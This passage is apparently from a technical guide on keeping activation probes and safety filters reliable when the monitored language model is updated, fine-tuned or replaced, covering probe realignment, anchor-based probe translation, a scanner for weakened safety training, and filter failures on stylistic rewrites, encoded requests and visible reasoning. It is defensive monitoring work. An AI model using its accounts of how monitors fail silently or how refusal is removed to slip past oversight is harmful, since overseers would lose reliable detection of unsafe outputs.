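Drift is also repairable without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model, which gives two activations for each prompt, and fitted a matrix *A* that turns the new activation into an approximation of the old one:

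*A* · *h*ₙₑᵥᵥ ≈ *h*ₒₗd

The old probe then reads *A* · *h*ₙₑᵥᵥ. In the example, *A* turns every vector back by 90 degrees, so (0, 1) becomes (1, 0) and the old probe gives its old score. The company doesn't have to apply the matrix to each token in live use, because

*w* · (*A* · *h*ₙₑᵥᵥ) = (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *h*ₙₑᵥᵥ

and it can store *A*ᵀ*w* as its new probe weights. In the example these are (0, 1), exactly the weights that a probe trained on the turned activations would learn.

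Duan tried this on 216 cells. In 105, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so none needed new labels or full retraining. His standard for repair is lenient, since a probe only has to recover half of its lost AUROC or get back above 70%. A probe that fell from 95% to 85% would count as repaired at 90%. The reported recoveries were much better than this standard requires. Privacy probes had lost 13 to 15 points and returned to between 85.3% and 86.1%, compared with 85.5% before the update. Harmfulness probes returned to at least 95.4%, compared with 95.1% before. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations or used a random rotation, the probes got much worse, so the repair depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

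Realignment is most useful to a team that has a probe but no longer has the data used to train it. A team that still has its labelled prompts can simply run them through the updated model and fit a new probe, without needing the old model. Realignment requires the old model's activations on the shared prompts, so a team that may want it later has to save them before retiring that model. Both methods need labelled examples to confirm that the repaired probe works and to set its threshold. Duan judged the repairs by AUROC, which would not reveal a shifted threshold.

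Duan also trained a predictor to rank probes by how much an update would harm them, using only information available before the update. For an unseen type of update, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. For an unseen model, its advantage over the table was only about 0.03. The predictor could help a provider with hundreds of probes decide which to test first, though a company with only two should test both.

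The benchmark covers models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, and its high-stakes task uses artificial prompts that are probably cleaner than real traffic. All fine-tuning used small adapters. The benchmark does not test other common changes, such as full retraining, a new tokenizer or a new release of the model. These could move the activations further, and a single linear map might not correct the shift.

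### Scanning an altered checkpoint

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model may not know what the previous owner did to it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents AMS, a scanner that checks a model's activations for signs of weakened safety training. It measures how far apart harmful and harmless content lie in the activations, in standard deviations (σ), and can compare the model's refusal direction with that of a reference model.

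The paper covers 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and finds four patterns:

| Change to safety training | Example | Separation | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or removed | Base models, Dolphin variants | 0.5–1.4σ | (little separation left) |
| Weight edit that weakens and turns the signal | An altered Llama 3.1 | 3.33σ | Cosine 0.30, about 73° |
| Weight edit that mainly turns the signal | An altered Gemma 2 9B | 4.54σ | Cosine 0.84, about 33° |
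| Fine-tuning that changes only behaviour | DarkIdol 1.2 Uncensored | 5.45σ | Unchanged |

DarkIdol complied with 97% of harmful test requests, although its activations looked normal. A probe could therefore keep detecting harmful prompts in a model that rarely refuses them. A successful probe test doesn't show that the model still refuses harmful requests, so the company has to test that separately.

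AMS is still an unreliable detector. It classified 10 of the 14 models correctly when the threshold for each was set using the other 13, and with so few models the true accuracy could be between about 42% and 92%. The separation measurements are also uncertain, with a median confidence interval 3.4σ wide. A large fall in separation is a reason to examine a checkpoint, but a normal reading is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

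### What to measure again

The amount of testing should depend on the change.

| Change | Likely effect on the old probe | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Usually small, with occasional large drops | Check recall and false positives at the old threshold |
| New system text or chat format | Activations shift although the weights stay the same | The same, and check that the probe still reads the intended token |
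| Fine-tuning, including LoRA and QLoRA | Often a large drop | Test every probe in full, then realign or retrain and set new thresholds |
| New release with the same width and depth | Runs without an error, with unknown accuracy | Test as after fine-tuning |
| Another family with the same width and depth | Accuracy near chance | Replace or translate the probe before launch |
| Different width | The probe can't run | Replace or translate the probe |
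| Same width, different depth | May run at the wrong layer | Choose a layer again and retrain, or translate the probe |

For any change after which the old probe still runs, the company can use the same procedure:

1. Before the change, save a test set that the probe has never seen, together with the old model's activations and scores. It should contain violations, harmless exchanges that resemble violations, and a large sample of ordinary traffic.
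2. Run exactly the same text through the new model, including the old model's answers. The labels still apply, so any difference in the scores comes from the new activations.
3. Apply the old probe with the old threshold, and record recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC.
4. If AUROC has held but the other two have moved, set a new threshold. If AUROC has fallen, train a fresh probe on the new activations. If that fails too, try other layers before concluding that the update has erased the information.
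5. If the probe reads answers, let the new model write its own and label a sample of them. The second step can't show how the probe handles the new model's style.

A thousand harmless exchanges are enough to notice if the false-positive rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. At 1%, the check would flag about ten of them, and that count typically varies by about three by chance, so twenty flags would stand out.

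A failed probe may stop flagging prompts altogether. In the two-dimensional example, every prompt scores zero after the 90-degree turn, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing. On a dashboard, this looks like a day without violations. A sudden fall in the flag rate after an update should therefore worry the company as much as a sudden rise. The flag rate can also shift because traffic has changed, so the company should rerun its saved test set before concluding that the probe has failed.

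A cascade makes such a failure harder to detect, because the second filter receives only the exchanges that the probe flags. The company could also send it a random sample of unflagged exchanges, but if only 100 in a million are violations, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one. Sending a few hundred known violations through the live system after each update would show much sooner whether the probe still works.

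## Translating an internal check to another model family

The homework company decides to replace Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama model's activations have 4,096 coordinates at each of 32 layers and the Qwen model's have 3,584 at each of 28, so the old probe can't run on the new model. The company has three options, which need different data. It can train a new probe, fit a map that converts the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates, or use a probe that reads how each activation compares with those from a shared set of reference prompts, called *anchors*.

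| Method | Needed from the new model | Needed from the old model | New labels for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Activations on labelled exchanges | Nothing | Often, for the new model's own answers |
| Fitted map | Activations on thousands of unlabelled texts | Activations on the same texts, and the probe | None |
| Anchors | Activations on a few hundred unlabelled prompts | A probe trained on comparisons with those prompts | None |

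Whichever method it chooses, the company still needs labelled exchanges to test the result and harmless traffic to set a threshold.

### Retraining with few violations

If the company has kept its labelled exchanges, it can run them through the new model, including the old model's answers, and fit a probe as before. Qwen2.5-7B would need about 150 quadrillion operations to read ten thousand exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, which would take only about 25 minutes on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second.

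Labeling takes the most work, because the new model's answers may look different from the old model's. If 100 exchanges in a million break the rules, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 random exchanges to find ten violations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how best to use so few violations. They trained probes to detect spam from Gemma-2-9B's activations and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B's.

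With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) worked better than training on only as many negatives as positives. AUROC rose by an average of 4.5 points on spam and 5.5 on honesty, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain was less than one point. A company with only a few violations should keep all its harmless examples and give the violations more weight in training.

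Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam messages based on the real ones. Doubling the positive examples this way raised recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples did. Expanding the set 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, possibly because they learned the style of the generated messages.

These results support keeping the extra negatives more strongly than they support the word "reliable" in the title. The averages cover the five best probe designs, which a team with ten positives could not easily identify in advance. The researchers also kept only examples for which the model itself could give the right answer. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives reduced recall by 3.1 points. Neither task involved harmful content, so the company would have to find out for itself how many examples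 of piercing violations it needs.

Translating a probe is more attractive when the company can't retrain it, for example because a vendor supplied it without the training examples or because privacy rules required the company to delete them. Bakker and Louizos also describe developing a probe on an accessible model and dataset, then using it on a restricted model with private data.

### Fitting a map between two models

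To fit a map, the company runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and looks for a matrix *A* and a constant vector *c* such that

*A* · *h*ₙₑᵥᵥ + *c* ≈ *h*ₒₗd

This map is *affine*, meaning linear plus a constant. *A* doesn't have to be square, so the two models can have different widths. Duan used similar matrices to repair probes after updates. As in those repairs, the company can combine the map with the old probe to get an ordinary probe on the new model, with weights *A*ᵀ*w* and constant *w* · *c* + *b*.

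For this pair of models, *A* has 4,096 × 3,584 entries, or about 14.7 million. Each row has 3,585 unknowns, including its constant, so the company needs at least that many texts to determine them. With fewer texts, many maps fit perfectly, but most would be wrong on other texts. *Ridge regression* selects one by penalising large weights.

To move only one probe, the company doesn't need the matrix. With ordinary least squares or ridge regression, it gets the same weights by fitting a new probe to the old probe's scores on the shared texts. The shared texts therefore have to include some that score high and some that score low. A map fitted to encyclopedia articles may reproduce most of the old activations well and still separate piercing instructions from warnings poorly. The new probe also inherits the old one's mistakes.

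Some evidence suggests that such maps work between language models. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, cite work by Chen and colleagues, who used affine maps in 2025 to transfer probes and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour). They also cite Bello and colleagues, whose hypothesis of linear representation transferability concerns models within one family. In the informal study of small models described earlier, a linear map preserved a topic classifier's accuracy between two Llama models but did much worse between Gemma and Qwen. The company should therefore expect translating its check from Llama to Qwen to be harder than translating it between Llama models.

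### Comparing activations with shared anchors

A fitted map has to be learned for every pair of models. Anchors avoid this by describing each activation in terms that both models share. The method rests on the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that models converge on a common geometry as they become more capable, so that prompts with related meanings have similar patterns of similarity and difference in each model. The same prompts could then be close together in two models even if all their coordinates differed.

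Bakker and Louizos choose *k* anchors, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, from their training prompts and run them through each model. They describe the activation *h*(*x*) of a new text *x* by its angle to each anchor's activation:

*r*(*x*) = [angle(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*₁)), …, angle(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*ₖ))]

angle(*u*, *v*) = arccos(*u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖))

Here ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. With 600 anchors, *r*(*x*) has 600 numbers whatever the model's width, and the tenth number always corresponds to the tenth anchor. A probe trained on these numbers in one model will therefore run on another.

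The two-dimensional example shows why this can work. In model A, harmful prompts are at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0). Suppose an anchor is at (1, 1). Its angle to the harmful prompts is 45 degrees and its angle to the harmless ones is 135 degrees, so a probe can flag anything below 90 degrees. Model B rotates the whole space by 90 degrees, which moves harmful prompts to (0, 1), harmless ones to (0, −1), and the anchor to (−1, 1). The angles are still 45 and 135 degrees, so the same probe works.

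The formula above uses one layer, and the company would have to decide which layer of the new model corresponds to the old one. The all-layer version removes that choice by joining the activations from all *L* layers into one long vector before measuring angles:

*g*(*x*) = [*h*₀(*x*), *h*₁(*x*), …, *h*_(L−1)(*x*)]

*R*(*x*) = [angle(*g*(*x*), *g*(*a*₁)), …, angle(*g*(*x*), *g*(*a*ₖ))]

Probes on *R*(*x*) did about as well as probes on a carefully chosen layer, so Bakker and Louizos make the all-layer version their default.

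All-layer comparisons take more computation than an ordinary probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, *g*(*x*) has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries, and comparing it with 600 anchors takes about 157 million operations per token, versus about 8,000 for an ordinary probe on one layer. The comparison still adds only about 1% to the model's 16 billion operations per token.

### What angles leave in place

Angles stay the same under rotation, reflection and overall rescaling, but not when a constant shift is added. Adding (0, 2) to every activation in model A moves harmful prompts to (1, 2), harmless ones to (−1, 2) and the anchor to (1, 3). The angles to the anchor fall to about 8 degrees for harmful prompts and 45 degrees for harmless ones, so the probe that flags everything below 90 degrees now flags all prompts.

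Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, deal with shifts by subtracting the average anchor activation first. They then use cosines instead of angles. If *Â* is the matrix whose rows are the centred anchor activations, each scaled to length 1, and *μ* is their average before centring, a linear probe with weights *q* on the anchor coordinates computes

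*q* · (*Â* · norm(*h* − *μ*)) = (*Â*ᵀ*q*) · norm(*h* − *μ*)

where norm scales a vector to length 1. The team can compute *Â*ᵀ*q* once and store it, which makes the translated probe almost as cheap as an ordinary one.

Unequal stretching is harder to remove. Tripling the second coordinate in model A moves the anchor to (1, 3), and the angles become about 72 and 108 degrees. The two kinds of prompt are still on the correct sides of 90 degrees, but the gap between them has shrunk from 90 degrees to 37. Differences in scale between layers can cause the same problem in the all-layer version. If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, that layer contributes a hundred times as much to each dot product.

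Bakker and Louizos scale each angle by its average and spread in the old model's training data. This worked for linear probes, but when small neural-network probes were moved between models, their AUROC fell to 57.7% on one safety dataset and 62.9% on the other. Rescaling with the new model's own anchors raised these figures to 76.5% and 78.0% without any new labels.

A translation formula can work only if both models represent the same prompts as similar. To test this, Bakker and Louizos hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them across two models using only the distances between anchors. Their program matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching, so the models share some geometry. Models from different families share much less. On Toxic-chat prompts, the program matched 46.8% of anchors for models from the same family but 5.3% for models from different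 families.

This agreement is also a poor predictor of whether a particular probe will transfer. The correlation between how well two models' anchor distances matched and how well probes transferred between them was 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero. A company that compares two models' geometry therefore still needs to run the labelled test.

### How well translated safety probes work

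Bakker and Louizos tested safety probes on six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. The task was again to predict Llama Guard 3's verdicts on answers to BeaverTails and Toxic-chat prompts. They used the all-layer version with 600 anchors and averaged the angles over all tokens in each answer.

The researchers treated each of the six models in turn as the new one and used probes from the other five. They chose among these probes without labels from the new model, by testing each probe on the other old models and selecting the one with the highest average AUROC.

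| Probe used on the new model | BeaverTails AUROC | Toxic-chat AUROC | BeaverTails recall at 10% FPR | Toxic-chat recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on the new model | 96.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Anchored, trained on the new model | 94.9% | 87.5% | 82.0% | 65.9% |
| Anchored, translated from the selected model | 86.4% | 83.6% | 63.5% | 53.0% |
| Anchored, translated, average of all five | 81.1% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 47.7% |

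Switching to anchors by itself lowers AUROC by at most 1.6 points. Moving to a new model lowers it more. Since guessing gives 50%, the selected probe keeps (86.4 − 50) / (94.9 − 50) = 81% of the anchored probe's advantage over chance on BeaverTails, and 90% on Toxic-chat. The paper's headline figure of at least 85% is an average over both datasets. Compared with an ordinary probe trained on the new model, which the company would otherwise build, the shares are 78% and 87%.

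The loss is larger when measured by recall. At a 10% false-positive rate, the selected probe misses about 36 of every 100 unsafe BeaverTails answers, compared with 14 for a new ordinary probe. Few services could block 10% of harmless answers, and at a lower false-positive rate the selected probe would miss more unsafe ones.

The homework company has used only one model, so it has no other source models to compare probes on. Unless it labels answers from a few more open models, the last row is the better estimate of what it will get. Two source models may be enough, since selection from a pool of two reached 86.5% on BeaverTails, the same as with five, although the five-model figure has a standard error of 4.6 points.

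The choice of source model can matter more than whether the source and target belong to the same family. Probes moved within a family averaged 84.9%, compared with 80.8% across families. Averages for individual source models ranged more widely, from 66.4% for Mistral-7B to 87.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's BeaverTails probe fell below chance on Llama-3.1-8B, at 42.9%, even though anchors worked well between these models in the other tests.

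A probe can sometimes be transferred from a much smaller model. On a trivia task where probes had to identify the correct answer, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 94.8% accuracy on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 96.0% reached by a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance. Even a probe trained on the smaller model reached only 68.2% there, so there was little signal for any probe to detect.

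A translated probe can also perform worse on prompts from a new source. When the researchers trained the anchored probe on BeaverTails and tested it on Toxic-chat, which contains real user conversations, it scored 70.2% on its original model and 65.1% after translation. When they trained it on Toxic-chat and tested it on BeaverTails, it scored 85.5% on its original model and 79.6% after translation. The Toxic-chat prompts were further from the nearest anchor, which suggests that poor anchor coverage contributed, although mixing anchors from both datasets did not consistently help. The company should still include anchors that resemble its own traffic and check whether they improve recall.

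### Models that don't fit the pattern

Bakker and Louizos then applied their probes, unchanged, to three models from families outside the original six. The table includes probes trained on each new model, which show how much of the signal is detectable. The last column is the approximate number of unsafe answers in a test set of 200.

| New model | Dataset | AUROC, trained on it | AUROC, translated | Unsafe answers |
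|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 95.1% | 79.2% | 2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 89.6% | 87.6% | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 85.6% | 63.0% | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 86.9% | 72.6% | 24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 85.2% | 57.5% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 73.1% | 66.9% | 21 |

The 57.5% is weak evidence that translation failed, because it depends on how the probe ranked about three unsafe answers and has a standard error of 12.6 points. The Toxic-chat results are based on more unsafe answers. In those results, translation worked well for OLMo, kept 73% of the available signal for GPT-OSS, and kept 61% for Gemma, where the AUROC had a standard error of 11.4 points. These results give the company little reason to trust an untested translation to an unfamiliar family.

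A mathematics test shows the failure more clearly. Probes predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether its final answer would be correct. Among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B, translated probes averaged 78.0%, about the same as ordinary probes trained on each model. On GPT-OSS-20B, translated probes scored 52.4%, close to guessing, although a probe trained on that model reached about 78.5%. GPT-OSS's representations contained the information, but the original probe's weights didn't match how it was arranged relative to the anchors.

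GPT-OSS is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, and Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may contribute. It can't be the whole explanation, because trivia probes worked very well when moved to GPT-OSS, predicting correct answers with an AUROC of 94.4%. GPT-OSS also reasons before it answers, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from the other models' solutions.

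Kim and Han found that Gemma-2-9B was another outlier. They compared it with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters) on ten distinctions, such as harmful versus benign requests and positive versus negative sentiment. For each distinction and model, they computed the difference between the two categories' average activations and expressed it in 300 shared anchor coordinates. Directions for the same distinction had an average cosine of 0.79 among the other four models, but only 0.19 between those models and Gemma.

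They then trained probes on four models at a time and tested them on the fifth, with 100 positive and 100 negative prompts for each distinction. The average AUROC was 0.95 when the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 0.74 when it was Gemma.

The 0.95 average includes some easy tasks. The toxicity test uses toxic internet comments as positive examples and news items as negative ones, so a probe could succeed by recognising the type of text. The harmful-request task avoids this by taking both harmful and harmless prompts from one dataset, and the probes still averaged 0.95. Without retraining, the same probes scored 0.96 on XSTest, which contains safe questions that sound dangerous. They scored 0.81 on JailbreakBench, partly because some of its "benign" prompts are borderline, such as a request for a story about a character who uses heroin.

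Kim and Han say their method needs no labels from the new model, but they chose each model's layer by comparing labelled directions across all five models. This choice could make the models look more alike than they are. It probably didn't inflate the detection results much, since reading every model at five-eighths of its depth gave almost the same average AUROC. A company with no labels could use that depth. The number of anchors also made little difference. On Mistral, 75 anchors gave an AUROC of 0.952 and 600 gave 0.959.

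Both groups got weak safety results on Gemma, although they used different generations of it and different anchor formulas. Neither group explains why. A few unusually large coordinates could dominate the angles, for example, but nobody has tested this for Gemma. For now, a company moving to Gemma should plan to retrain its probe.

### Moving a safety direction to an image generator

Poppi and colleagues tried a transfer between less similar models, from language models to image generators. They ran 1,000 pairs of prompts through a language model, each pair describing nearly the same scene in a safe and an unsafe version. The average difference between the safe and unsafe activations gave a safety direction. To transfer this direction to the image generator, they fitted a map using 27,000 benign texts, mostly image captions and encyclopedia passages. They used no unsafe prompts to fit the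 map or the direction in the image generator.

The translated direction *v* changes each activation in the image generator's text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into vectors:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. Poppi and colleagues tested two linear maps, a rotation and a ridge regression, as well as a small neural network. The table gives the share of 4,703 risky prompts that produced an unsafe image, with Llama-3.1-8B as the source.

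| Image generator | Unmodified | Direction learned in the generator | Translated by rotation | Translated by ridge regression | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 8.5% | 3.8% | 11.0% | 28.1% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 9.6% | 3.5% | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 16.3% | 8.7% | 17.1% | 22.2% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 17.1% |

The ridge-translated direction worked nearly as well as one the researchers learned in the generator itself with unsafe prompts. Rotation produced fewer unsafe images but often reduced image quality more. On Z-Image-Turbo, it raised the FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from a reference set, from 31.7 to 73.5. Some of the images there may count as safe only because they no longer show what the user asked for.

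Random directions also reduced unsafe images on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, so part of the effect on those two models comes from disturbing the encoder in any direction. On the Flux models, the translated direction greatly reduced unsafe images while a random direction had almost no effect, which is stronger evidence that the safety direction itself transferred.

The networks involved are also more alike than "another model family" suggests. Every image generator in the test uses a text encoder, and two of those encoders come from the Qwen family of language and vision-language models. The experiment shows that a direction can be transferred from one text-processing network to another using only benign examples. It doesn't show how well the direction would detect a harmful prompt, because Poppi and colleagues used it to change the images and did not build a filter.

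### Why detecting, steering and suppressing can come apart

A team can use a direction to *detect* harmful prompts by measuring how far activations lie along it, to *steer* the model by adding or subtracting it, or to *suppress* a behaviour by removing the part of each activation that lies along it. A direction that works well for one of these uses may fail for another.

Suppose a model refuses exactly when the first coordinate of an activation is positive. The second coordinate represents informal tone, which has no effect on refusal. In the training data, harmful prompts happen to be informal and lie at (1, 1), while harmless ones are formal and lie at (−1, −1). A team finds the direction *d* = (0.28, 0.96), which mostly measures tone.

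- Detection works. Harmful prompts score 1 × 0.28 + 1 × 0.96 = 1.24, and harmless ones score −1.24.
- Steering works with enough force. Subtracting 4*d* from a harmful prompt's activation gives (−0.12, −2.84). The first coordinate is now negative, so the model stops refusing.
- Suppression fails. Removing the part along *d* means subtracting 1.24*d*, which leaves about (0.65, −0.19). The first coordinate is still positive, so the model still refuses.

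The detector would also fail on formal harmful requests, which lie at (1, −1) and score −0.68. Steering tests would not reveal this.

In informal experiments on Gemma 2, an independent researcher found a direction that could be used to both detect and steer refusal, but removing it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. After correcting for variation unrelated to refusal, the researcher found a different direction whose removal lowered the rate by 17 points.

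Kim and Han's translated probes detected bias in Mistral, but the translated directions were not useful for steering it. The probes separated biased from unbiased examples with an AUROC of 0.98 for gender and 0.97 for race. Without steering, Mistral gave biased answers to 25% of the gender questions. Adding the translated direction at strength 5 raised this to 44%, and subtracting it at the same strength also raised it, to 32%. Adding and subtracting a random direction gave similar rates, 40% and 31%. At these strengths, disturbing the model at all seems to matter about as much as which direction is used.

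Their refusal direction steered better, but the reported gains should be interpreted carefully. On JailbreakBench, the refusal rate rose by 43 points between steering strengths of −5 and +5. The rate was 33% without steering and rose to 65% with the refusal direction, but a random direction also raised it to 47%. The measure counts any answer that Llama Guard 3 classifies as safe as a refusal, so it would include irrelevant answers.

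The homework company only needs its probe to detect violations, so it should judge a translated probe by its recall and false positives on the new model. It should run separate tests before using the same direction to change what the assistant writes.

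## Moving a separate enforcement model to another generating model

When the homework company replaces Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, its enforcement model keeps running. It still takes text in the same format, and it gives a particular question and answer the same verdict whichever model wrote the answer. In that narrow sense, a text filter doesn't depend on the generating model.

A separate enforcement model's error rates can change when the generating model changes, even though its verdict on any given text stays the same. The false-positive rate is an average over the harmless answers the generating model writes, recall is an average over the harmful ones, and a new model writes different answers. A filter on prompts is less affected because users write the prompts.

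### What the new model writes differently

Style alone can make a filter miss violations. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each of four filters missed.

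| Filter | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Llama Guard 3 caught the harmful stories but also flagged 18% of the harmless ones, compared with 12% of the original harmless answers. Each percentage comes from only 50 answers, so WildGuard's increase was five answers. Two chat models are also more likely to differ in their use of headings and lists than in whether they tell stories, and bullet points made little difference.

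A filter that checks every sentence also wrongly stops a larger share of answers when the answers are longer. If it flags one harmless sentence in 10,000, independently of the others, it will stop about 0.1% of harmless ten-sentence answers and about 0.4% of harmless forty-sentence answers.

The new model may also answer in languages that the company never tested. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 filters on English and Chinese, and 17 of them scored higher on Chinese for both prompts and answers. That is encouraging for Chinese but is little evidence of how filters perform in less common languages. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Chinese makes up 27% of that filter's training data and Thai 2.5%.

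If the new model can call tools, a violation may appear in a search query or an outgoing message but not in the answer, so the connecting software has to pass that text to the filter too.

A more capable model may also write things that the filter can't interpret. Wu and colleagues included prompts that hide a request in a simple code. On the answers to these prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 8%, compared with 81% on all answers. A stronger generating model can decode and answer requests that a weaker one may not, so upgrading the generating model can make an unchanged filter less effective.

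### Visible reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can contain harmful detail even when the answer is a refusal. Wu and colleagues collected 5,000 examples, each containing a prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer. The models were Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and versions of both edited to suppress refusals. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote.

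The 18 filters had an average F1 of 76% on prompts, 71% on answers and 66% on reasoning. WildGuard fell from 86% on prompts to 60% on reasoning. A filter that flagged all the reasoning would have scored 63%, because 46% of it was unsafe. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 80% on reasoning, almost the same as on answers, and the best filter, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84%.

Training on reasoning seems to help, but it is unclear how much. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard partly on the output of reasoning models. It then built a test by giving prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset to such models and having people label the results. WildGuard's F1 fell from 84% on the original BeaverTails answers to 71% on the new test, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's fell from 87% to 84%. But in Wu and colleagues' independent test, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 84% on answers and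 76% on reasoning.

A team that moves to a reasoning model has to decide whether its policy covers the model's reasoning. If users never see the reasoning, the team may want to check only the answer. A filter that receives both as one text may block a proper refusal because of the reasoning that preceded it.

### The same filters on different models' answers

In an early study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran nine filters on ten models' answers to adversarial prompts and found that filter performance varied widely between generating models. Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 60% on Llama 2's answers to 91% on Starling's. WildGuard's ranged from 80% to 95%.

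Liu and colleagues suggest that filters generalise poorly when their training answers come from a single model. Aegis-Guard, for example, was trained on answers from Mistral, and the first Llama Guard was trained on answers from Meta's Llama models. But the first Llama Guard did worst on Llama 2, with an F1 of 44%. Seven of the other eight filters also did worst on Llama 2, including those trained on answers from many models.

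A simpler explanation is that Llama 2 may have given few harmful answers. F1 depends on how common harmful answers are. Suppose a filter has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. If half the answers are harmful, its F1 is 90%. If only 5% are, most of its flags are mistakes and its F1 is 47%. A company that moves to a safer model could therefore see its filter's F1 fall even if the filter's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

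The study also measured calibration error, the average gap between a filter's confidence and its accuracy. WildGuard's was 9% on answers from Qwen and 37% on answers from Koala. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing for every generating model, so the company can't assume that a threshold chosen for one will suit another.

Wu and colleagues' newer results give more support to the claim that text filters are portable. The table compares F1 on text from the two Qwen3 models with F1 on text from the two Gemma 4 models.

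| Filter | Reasoning, Qwen3 | Reasoning, Gemma 4 | Answers, Qwen3 | Answers, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.1% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 75.6% | 76.1% | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 84.9% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| WildGuard | 55.7% | 66.8% | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 66.8% | 58.4% | 66.6% | 58.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 62.7% | 53.1% | 62.0% | 51.2% |

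The first three filters hardly changed, and Qwen3Guard had no real advantage on text from its own family. The other three changed by up to 11 points. A difference in the share of unsafe text could explain part of this, but probably not all, since WildGuard did better on Gemma while Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma did worse. Something in the writing itself also seems to affect those filters.

This is a good reason for the homework company to start with one of the stable filters, but it would still need to test it. The comparison covers two families of small models, and F1 on a set where nearly half the text is unsafe doesn't show how a filter performs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The Aligner results were similarly uneven, with large gains on some of its 11 generating models and almost none on others.

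### A classifier that failed without warning

The worst failure comes from a different task. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule had Llama-3.1-8B play a text-based grid game as characters with assigned values and motivations. They trained one classifier to identify a character's moral outlook from nine options, such as "lawful good", and another to identify its motivation from four, such as wealth or safety. Then they froze both classifiers and ran them on games played by other models.

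| Model playing the game | Moral outlook identified | Motivation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used for training) | 34.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 25% |

The classifier did worst on moral outlook with the larger Llama model, even though that model belongs to the same family as the original. It labeled 99% of the larger model's games "lawful good". A separate judge, which didn't know which model had played, rated the larger model's role-play as coherent and faithful as that of the others. But the larger model's questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the original, and Starace and Soule attribute the concentration on one label to such differences in expression.

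The study tested behaviour classification rather than content moderation. Its classifiers took numerical summaries of the text and game statistics as input, and were trained on a single model's games. Harmful instructions are probably easier to recognise in a new style than a character's moral outlook, which the classifier identified only a third of the time even on games like those it was trained on. The study is still a useful warning about monitoring, because the classifier kept producing valid labels after it had stopped working, and a team that checked only for software errors would have missed the failure.

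### Robustness against attackers

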